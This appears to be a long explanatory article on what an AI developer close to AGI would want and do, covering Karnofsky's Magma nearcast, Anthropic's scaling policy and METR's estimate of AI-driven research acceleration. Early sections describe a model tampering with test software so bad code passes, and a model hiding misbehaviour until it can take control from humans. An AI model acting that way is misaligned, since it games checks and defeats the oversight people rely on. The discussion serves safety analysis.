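# What a Developer Close to Building AGI Would Want, Need and Do First

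## What it means to be a month or a year from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An organisation that succeeds, or comes close, will have to make several large decisions quickly. Its leaders must work out what they have built, what to use it for first, how to protect it from theft, whether to slow down for safety, what to tell governments and whether to sell it. They will probably have rivals close behind them, and they may not know how safe their AI is.

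The developer is whichever organisation has built AGI or expects to do so within a month or a year. The term covers its leaders, staff and owners, who may not all want the same thing.

Some people in the industry think AGI is near. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company could create an AGI-level system for internal use by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from ZN.UA. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond the best humans, may arrive as soon as 2027. Forecasts like these have often been wrong, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to sound confident. Even so, a leading company that takes these forecasts seriously has to plan for having a year or less.

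### The basic terms

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) works through this situation for an imaginary company called Magma, a name the researcher Ajeya Cotra coined. Holden Karnofsky was then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. Magma is also useful for explaining the terms.

Suppose Magma has trained a powerful AI model. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the research or paying for the training.

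Magma's engineers begin to use the model to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, in which only people inside the organisation use the system. External deployment begins when Magma makes the model available to customers or the public. Months may pass between the two, and outsiders may not know the model exists during that time. Altman's forecast was about an internal system, so customers could learn of such a system well after the staff did.

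Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. If Magma asks its model for a program that passes certain tests, an aligned model writes a working program, while a misaligned one might tamper with the testing software so that a bad program appears to pass. If the people checking the work don't notice and reward the result, they train the model to tamper again.

Magma's lead is the time a rival would need to reach Magma's current capabilities. Spending the lead means using part of that time on safety or other work that does not make the AI more capable. If a thief passes the weights to a rival that has the chips to run them, the lead disappears at once.

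A lead is hard to measure even without theft. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, plots Anthropic's models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Between 5 February and 7 April 2026, they went from about 153 points to about 161 (as read from the graph), a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. If Magma were eight points ahead of its nearest rival, its lead would be about six months if the rival improved at the older pace, but only about two at the newer pace. Magma's leaders therefore need to know how fast the rival will improve as well as how capable it is today, and the rival has good reason to keep both secret.

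### What fits into a month, and what needs a year

A developer that expects AGI in a month can only work with what it already has. It can move staff from product work to safety testing, shift chips to one project, limit who can use the new model, and call the officials and rival executives its leaders already know. With a year, it also has time to hire, build, negotiate and lobby.

The table below gives rough times. The times for the quickest actions and for hiring, agreements, laws and data centres are estimates based on ordinary business and politics. The other rows are based on Anthropic's experience with its safety framework, the company's published rules for what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes some of that experience, and the revision dates come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

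| Action | Time needed | Within a month? | Within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move staff and chips to another project | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Limit access to the model inside the company | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Call existing contacts in government or at rivals | Days | Yes | Yes |
| Revise the safety framework | Four to six weeks between small revisions in 2026; about a year of internal argument for the large one | Small changes | Yes |
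| Hire senior researchers and security staff | Several months | No | Yes |
| Agree a merger or a safety deal with a rival | Months to more than a year | No | Perhaps |
| Get convincing evidence on whether a model is dangerous | More than nine months in one case at Anthropic | No | Perhaps |
| Get a law passed | Often more than a year | No | Perhaps |
| Build a large data centre | One to three years | No | In part |
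| Protect weights against state-backed thieves | More than two years, unless development stops | No | No |

The last row is a problem for any developer, because even one that starts this work a year before AGI is starting too late. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that level of protection within about two years without pausing development or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Yet the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models needing such protection would arrive in that time.

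Evidence about danger also takes a long time to gather. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that one of its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer with a month will mostly have to rely on evidence it already has.

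Much of what a developer can do in the last month before AGI depends on how well it has prepared. It can share safety findings with a competitor quickly if lawyers have already drafted the terms. It can get a fair hearing from a minister if its leaders have already met the minister and know which officials would call for more caution and which for more speed.

A year of preparation is also easier to see from outside than a month of it, because it leaves traces such as job advertisements, building permits, merger filings and lobbying records. A developer that only reassigns its own staff and chips for a month may leave almost no trace.

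At either distance, outsiders have fewer options than the developer, because they can persuade or protest but don't control the chips, the staff or the model. In *If AGI were coming in a year what should we do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the person asking imagined several projects close to AGI, with one a few months ahead. One participant could think of no politically acceptable action that would still prevent AGI. Another suggested working out which existing safety methods could run side by side without interfering with each other. A third would have put most of their savings into a publicity campaign, hoping to delay AGI by weeks or months. These forum comments are weak evidence, but the difficulty they describe is real.

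The developer can be wrong about the date. If its leaders believe they have a year and AI-assisted research brings AGI in a month, they lose the chance to do most of what is in the lower half of the table. If they believe they have a month and AGI takes two more years, they will have interrupted their business and alarmed their government needlessly, and both the company and the government may take the next warning less seriously.

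### Karnofsky's nearcast

A nearcast is an analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and some writers use the term where others would write AGI. A near and familiar world is easier to picture in detail. People would also have the least time to react if AI arrived soon, so thinking in advance is most useful for that case. But people reason poorly about hypothetical futures, and parts of any nearcast will probably look wrong later.

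In Karnofsky's version, Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. It trains its models through human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Roughly, people repeatedly approve or disapprove of what the AI does until it becomes good at winning approval. Magma also has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable, perhaps because it is well ahead in money, methods or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.

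Karnofsky supposes, following Cotra, that the ordinary way of training such a model would produce an AI that tries to take control from humans. Magma could not easily tell whether it had built one. If its staff punished every piece of bad behaviour they saw, and trusted the model once they saw no more, they might only have taught it to wait until it could succeed. This leaves Magma with two risks:

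- Action risk is the risk that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe. Magma deploys the model to make money or cure diseases, and the model turns out to have goals that nobody intended.
- Inaction risk is the risk that someone else deploys dangerous AI while the developer holds back. Magma decides not to build the model, and a less careful company builds one instead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying the model today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, that six months of safety work would cut this to 4%, and that a rival's model would carry a 20% chance if it came first. If there is a 5% chance that the rival deploys within those six months, the total risk of waiting is about 5% (0.05 × 20% plus 0.95 × 4%), or half the risk of deploying now. If the chance that the rival deploys is 90%, the risk of waiting is about 18%, and deploying now looks safer.

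This calculation rests on the generous assumption that the rival's model stops being a danger once Magma has deployed its own. If the rival can still cause a catastrophe a few months later, Magma gains much less by going first. Magma's leaders would also choose the numbers themselves, and people who want to go first may easily persuade themselves that doing so makes the world safer.

Anthropic's policy follows similar reasoning. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its promises to delay therefore depend on what competitors are doing. One promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no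 competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". The promise doesn't specify a number of months. Anthropic adds that it may also pause in other circumstances, at its leaders' discretion.

#### Magma's goals and the monitoring agency

Magma's overall aim, as Karnofsky puts it, should be to make a catastrophe caused by less cautious developers less likely without causing one itself. Before it has an AI that it can trust, this gives it four goals:

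- Alignment. Magma works on making its most powerful systems safe, and on testing whether it has succeeded.
- Security. Magma protects the weights and its training methods from thieves. The same measures help to contain a model that is not yet safe and might look for security holes of its own.
- Deals with other companies. These range from sharing information to full mergers. If rivals own shares in Magma, they profit from its success and have less reason to race it. Such deals may become easier to strike as AGI approaches, because by then it is clearer who is ahead.
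- Public goods. Magma publishes or shares things that make everyone safer, such as demonstrations of an AI deceiving its supervisors, or methods for preventing this.

The second and fourth goals can conflict. A finding about how to make a model safe may also help a rival make a more powerful one, and proof that an AI is dangerous often also shows that it is capable. In the nearcast, Magma handles this by sharing sensitive findings only with cautious developers, so someone still has to decide which developers qualify.

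Besides Magma, the nearcast includes an imaginary International AI Agency, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. It tracks every project that might be close to transformative AI, checks safety measures, shares useful findings and helps companies reach agreements. It can censure a dangerous project and, if governments have given it the power, shut the project down.

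#### Three phases

Magma and the agency pass through three phases, although the boundaries between them may be hard to see at the time.

In phase 1, nobody has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma pursues the four goals above, and the agency monitors the field.

Phase 2 begins when Magma has such an AI but careless developers elsewhere could still deploy a dangerous one. Magma now uses its AI to reduce that danger. The AI can find and repair security holes before a hostile system exploits them, look for signs of misaligned AI at large, and develop better alignment methods for other companies to use. Magma also keeps improving its models so that the safe ones stay ahead of the unsafe ones.

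This may not be enough, because dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times the resources, or the careless developers might overtake Magma. In that case the agency, with Magma's support, may ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, if necessary through cyberattacks or the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy an AI it does not fully trust, because it expects others to deploy something worse.

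Phase 3 begins when the risk from misaligned AI has become low worldwide. The main worry is then how people use AI that obeys them, including in attempts to seize power.

### Where a real developer may differ from Magma

Karnofsky writes about what Magma should do, and assumes that it means well and is competent enough to act on its intentions. The nearcast is advice for a good developer in a fairly fortunate position. It is not a forecast of what OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else would do. A real developer may break several of its assumptions:

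- It may have no lead to spend. Six months to two years is a comfortable margin, and a developer that is two months ahead could not follow most of the plan.
- It may not know its lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.
- It may not want to slow down. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the idea that every developer would like to go slower and races only because the others do. If that is right, better agreements between companies would solve only part of the problem.
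- It may not act as one person. Magma has a single view of the risk, while a real company has investors, a board, a chief executive and staff who may disagree.
- It may have no agency to turn to. No international body has the powers described above, and Anthropic's policy still treats outside control of all leading developers as something to work towards.
- It may not get a clear signal. Magma knows that transformative AI is near. A real developer may see a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and never reach a day on which everyone agrees that the situation has changed.
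- It may not live in a world like that of 2022. AI already speeds up AI research, so the final year may include much faster progress than the years before it.

Karnofsky's later position shows how much depends on a developer's lead. Magma was far enough ahead to wait at least six months without losing much. Writing about Anthropic in 2026, Karnofsky opposed slowing down alone, arguing that other developers would not follow and that a company unable to prove its AI dangerous would seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky allowed that a pause by one company might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but thought promising one in advance would be a mistake.

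### Kinds of evidence

There is no public record of a developer that already had AGI making these decisions, so the evidence is indirect and some of it is weak.

Scenarios and plans, such as the nearcast, can show which options exist and which of them conflict, but not how likely anyone is to choose a given option. Game theory can show what sensible rivals would do given certain payoffs, for example that each may take more risk than any of them would like. The answer depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones. Simulation games, in which people play company heads and officials, can bring out reactions that a lone author would miss, but the players have no fortunes or careers at stake.

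Companies' stated commitments are better evidence of what their leaders find acceptable in public than of what they will do under pressure. Anthropic's earlier framework included a pledge to stop training beyond a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026, partly because its competitors were not bound by similar pledges. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives another reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

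Some readers who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* felt misled. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and argued that a promise the company can change at any time is no commitment. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepts that the company let people form a different impression. The dispute makes little difference to predicting what a developer would do, because on either account whoever leads the company at the time decides whether to pause. Those leaders can also change the rules quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The board must approve a change, but the company may publish it on the day it takes effect.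 A developer a month from AGI could therefore rewrite its framework within that month, and the public might get no warning.

The best available evidence of how a developer close to AGI would behave is what companies did in 2025 and 2026, particularly where acting meant giving up money or time. Their own accounts of their work deserve more caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Even well-documented conduct comes from a period when Karnofsky, for one, did not think existing models posed a high catastrophic risk. A developer that believes AGI is weeks away might be more careful than these companies have been, or more hurried.

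## How a developer judges how close it is

A developer's staff can measure how capable their models are, how fast the models are improving, and how much of the improvement comes from AI helping with the research, but no test can predict the date on which the developer will reach AGI. AI's contribution to the research has a large effect on that date. If AI speeds up AI research, and each better model speeds it up further, a developer that plans around last year's pace will expect AGI later than it arrives.

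Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it let outside researchers study its internal data in 2026.

### What the developer can measure

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose results people or software can grade, are the simplest place to start. The developer plots each model's score against the model's date and checks whether scores are rising faster. It can do this better than outsiders because it can include unreleased models and date each model by the day most employees could use it. But benchmarks become less useful once models solve nearly all the tasks, because a better model can't score much higher. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to reach this point by August 2026, and that the company had become less confident in its assessment.

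The developer can also measure how much of its own work AI does. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article reports results from two internal tests. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the other test, each new model is asked to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

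These figures show that AI has become much better at parts of the job, but not how much faster the whole job goes. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what eight times the code would mean for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa used gives a more than twofold speed-up for each researcher. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

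A developer can also ask its staff how much AI tools speed up their work. People tend to report large speed-ups, but the answer depends on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR measured it. Speed and value can differ because the extra work people complete is not necessarily as valuable as the rest.

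The forecast for the next training run is the only one of these measures that covers a future model. The developer's researchers can test new methods on small models and use the results to estimate how well a large one will do. A good forecast gives the leaders some months of warning. Outsiders rarely see these forecasts, which would be valuable to a rival.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR staff were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power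 used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR relied on records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

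The public part of the evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the scores. The last row of the table comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong posts by a user who redrew METR's graph.

| Method | Pace of improvement since the change, compared with before |
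|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| A one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 times after the jump |

The confidence interval in the top row makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as Brinsa explains. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficult the tasks are, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR has two possible explanations for the 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later climb look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies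 do.

A single jump brings AGI closer by a fixed amount, while a steeper line also brings every later model forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump, but that the newer internal models make this hard to maintain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement.) Even dprkay, who suspected a jump, needed a steeper line after it to match the data.

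#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. That figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

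The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the pace of progress, so it does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. Suppose the pace has gone from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described early signs of such contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But readers can't check that finding because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

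#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecast details. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

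METR's work had other limits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

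The safest conclusion from the public evidence alone is that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, by anywhere from slightly to nearly threefold. The narrower claim that its pace has roughly doubled, mainly because of AI, depends on trusting METR. One reason to trust it is that it does not seem to have sought this result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

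### How much faster the researchers must be working

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji. The figure also seems hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures may fit together. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

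1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. Research improves only the efficiency. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. To double the total while compute grows as before, efficiency must then improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If efficiency normally supplies two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
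2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, progress grows with the square root of their speed. Improving efficiency two to three times as fast therefore takes researchers who are four to nine times as fast.
3. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. At a faster pace they run out of easy ones sooner, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's guess for the speed-up needed today is about ten.

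A tenfold speed-up in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. One researcher sped up this way gets more done than a team of ten, because ten people have to divide up the work and wait for each other.

The guess of ten is close to the staff's figure of 12, but both are weak. The calculation assumes that labour and compute matter equally, and a different assumption would change the answer a lot. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition and calls even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for the AI Anthropic had then. If both judgements were right when made, AI's help to researchers grew very quickly in 2026. Alternatively, progress may not have doubled, or AI may be a smaller part of the reason than METR thinks.

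A developer should distinguish faster engineering work from faster model development. A company whose engineers feel five times as fast may be developing models only slightly faster than before. If it forecasts progress at five times the earlier rate, it will expect AGI far too soon.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. An early version defined this as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether that meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic later clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress. If Cotra is right, doubling researchers' productivity would be much easier to reach.

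A developer could meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think it is close to that. The threshold can also be met through the overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
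- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and not just more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The answer depends on the baseline. By the simple arithmetic above, Anthropic's progress is double what it was in the past but only about 1.7 times what it would be now without AI.

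#### The August risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above two plausible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees only "less than two" could reasonably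 imagine 1.3.

METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The disagreement was therefore about how close the company was and how to describe this.

METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It wrote that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

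#### The share-offering document

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In the prospectus it filed on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates research and development. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade news report, adds that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

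Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording. On 10 November Anthropic filed another version, in which it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain.

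The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other forecasts where the company's research is going. But a forecast is harder to check than a graph of past results, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The forecast appeared in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

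Meeting the threshold did not stop anything, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

#### How OpenAI's thresholds compare

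Developers draw the line in different places. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached the lower level, "High", if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the upper level, "Critical", was for a generation of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. A company moving at twice its old pace could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's upper level.

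### When a sprint looks possible

Rivals may also act on the developer's estimate. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that AGI had become achievable through a very large engineering project, like the one that built the first atomic bombs.

Levin and Maas's main idea is that money helps only once researchers have broken a problem into parts. If the US government had spent 40% of national income on building a nuclear weapon in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had one by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had a list of separate problems that large teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas call this later stage the runway. A government on the runway can "sprint", or finish within a few years by spending a great deal.

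While AGI is far away whatever anyone does, cooperation is fairly easy because breaking an agreement brings only modest rewards. Once a government thinks a sprint would succeed, the reward becomes enormous and close. It may also reason that the other side could sprint too, and begin before it is sure. The change can therefore be sudden, and because it depends on what people believe, a mistaken belief that AGI is near could start a race just as well as a correct one.

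Levin and Maas suggest six signs that the runway has begun:

- Researchers have a clear list of the remaining problems.
- They know roughly how much progress a given amount of compute, data or money will buy.
- Progress depends mainly on things that money can buy.
- Several approaches can go ahead at once, so that one failure does not stop the project.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments begin to behave differently.

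In 2020, a developer could buy more chips, but hiring twice as many researchers did not bring twice as many good ideas. A developer whose AI can do useful research can buy more of that research by running more copies. It can also try more ideas at once and get results sooner, as some Anthropic staff say they already do.

Companies' spending has changed as well. Levin and Maas took a sprint to mean spending about $80 billion a year, which they thought private companies could not afford. They noted that no AI lab then had even a few billion dollars a year. By October 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, and the company evidently believes it knows how to use the money.

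A developer could still be wrong about how close it is. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent about $100 million a year on an ambitious AI programme between 1983 and 1993, and misjudged how much was left to discover. AGI may also depend on one last unexpected idea, in which case none of these signs will give any warning.

### False alarms and late recognition

Suppose a developer needs 24 more months of progress at the old pace to reach AGI. The pace then doubles, and nobody notices for six months. By then the developer has made 12 months' worth of progress, and the rest will take six months at the new pace. Its leaders believe they have 18 months left.

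Suppose a developer's leaders mistake a one-time jump, worth six months of progress, for a doubled pace. They expect AGI in nine months when it is 18 months away. They may then rush out a model they don't trust because they think a rival is about to finish.

A developer that waits for benchmark results is more likely to recognize its progress too late than too early, because the research behind a high score took place months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in its November filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. This is a good reason for its policy to count expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, though forecasts leave leaders more room for wishful thinking.

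A developer may have reasons to want a high estimate of its own progress. Investors pay more for a company that seems about to pull ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's first prospectus as saying that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures on AI-written code were unaudited and came out days after the company had filed to go public. A company also has a reason to include warnings in its prospectus, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out.

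Other pressures push the estimate down. As GovAI pointed out about Anthropic's earlier rules, a company that declares a threshold crossed may have to accept expensive measures. A high estimate may also bring in regulators, alarm the public or lead rivals to infer that a faster method exists. It can also embarrass the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's findings less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

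Anthropic's statements in 2026 moved in the direction these pressures would suggest. In its August safety report, the company gave the public the cautious figure of "less than two", and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. But by November it had newer models and three more months of data, so the change may simply reflect better evidence. An outsider would need the company's forecasts from both months to test this, and Anthropic has published neither.

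Outsiders can watch what the company does with its money and people. Levin and Maas suggest looking for unusual changes, such as a lab suddenly seeking far more funding or a government starting to treat AI research as a national secret. These signs are ambiguous, since a company may raise money because it expects AGI or because investors are unusually willing to fund it that year. They are more informative when the company gives something up, for example by moving chips from paying customers to its own research.

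## What the people in charge want, and who decides

Much of what a developer does in the first week would depend on what its leaders want and who can overrule them. Even with equally good models and equal leads over rivals, one developer might sell its model to banks while another might give it to a dozen researchers and tell nobody else.

### Motives and first actions

A developer's leaders may want to make money, carry out the company's stated mission, or be the scientists who solved intelligence. They may fear that someone worse will build AGI first. They may also want power for themselves or an advantage for their country. Most people have several of these motives, and may not know which is strongest until they have to give one up for another.

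The table shows what each motive would probably lead a developer to do first if it outweighed the others. The entries are inferences.

| Motive | Likely first action | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Turn the model into products, starting with the customers who pay most | Private trials with large companies, new prices, talks with investors |
| Stated mission | Put the model to work on what the mission names, such as medicine or safety, even at a cost | Chips moved away from paying customers, results given away |
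| Scientific ambition | Try the model on famous open problems and start the next training run | Sudden research results, large training runs with no obvious product |
| Fear of a worse winner | Speed up AI research, tighten security and keep quiet | Fewer publications, more security staff, public warnings about a particular rival |
| Personal power | Limit the best model to the leader's circle and weaken anyone who could object | Departures from the board and safety teams, changes to voting rights |
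| National loyalty | Offer the model to the country's security agencies | Defence contracts, former officials on the payroll, foreign customers cut off |

Several motives lead to the same first action, putting the AI to work on building better AI. A developer that wants profit, scientific credit or victory over a rival has reason to do this. So does one that wants to cure diseases, if it expects the next model to be much better at medicine. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about a developer's motives from this action. They can learn more from cases where the motives conflict, such as when the same chips could either serve customers or run safety tests.

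Leaders' own accounts usually combine several motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for wanting AI to speed up medicine, citing his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later and an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also argues that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. The essay therefore combines a sense of mission with a fear that someone worse will win, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in both conclusions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower race. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it is about whether the industry should police itself at all.

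In November, Amodei (2026) added an argument about responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models. When many organisations can build powerful AI, it therefore matters a great deal how they do it. This is a good reason to be careful, but it is a reason to take part only if the company is more careful than whoever would take its place, which its own leaders are badly placed to judge. In *Bengio*, an open letter to AI researchers, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) describes each American company as believing that it must finish first because only it would deploy AI morally, though at most one of them can be right.

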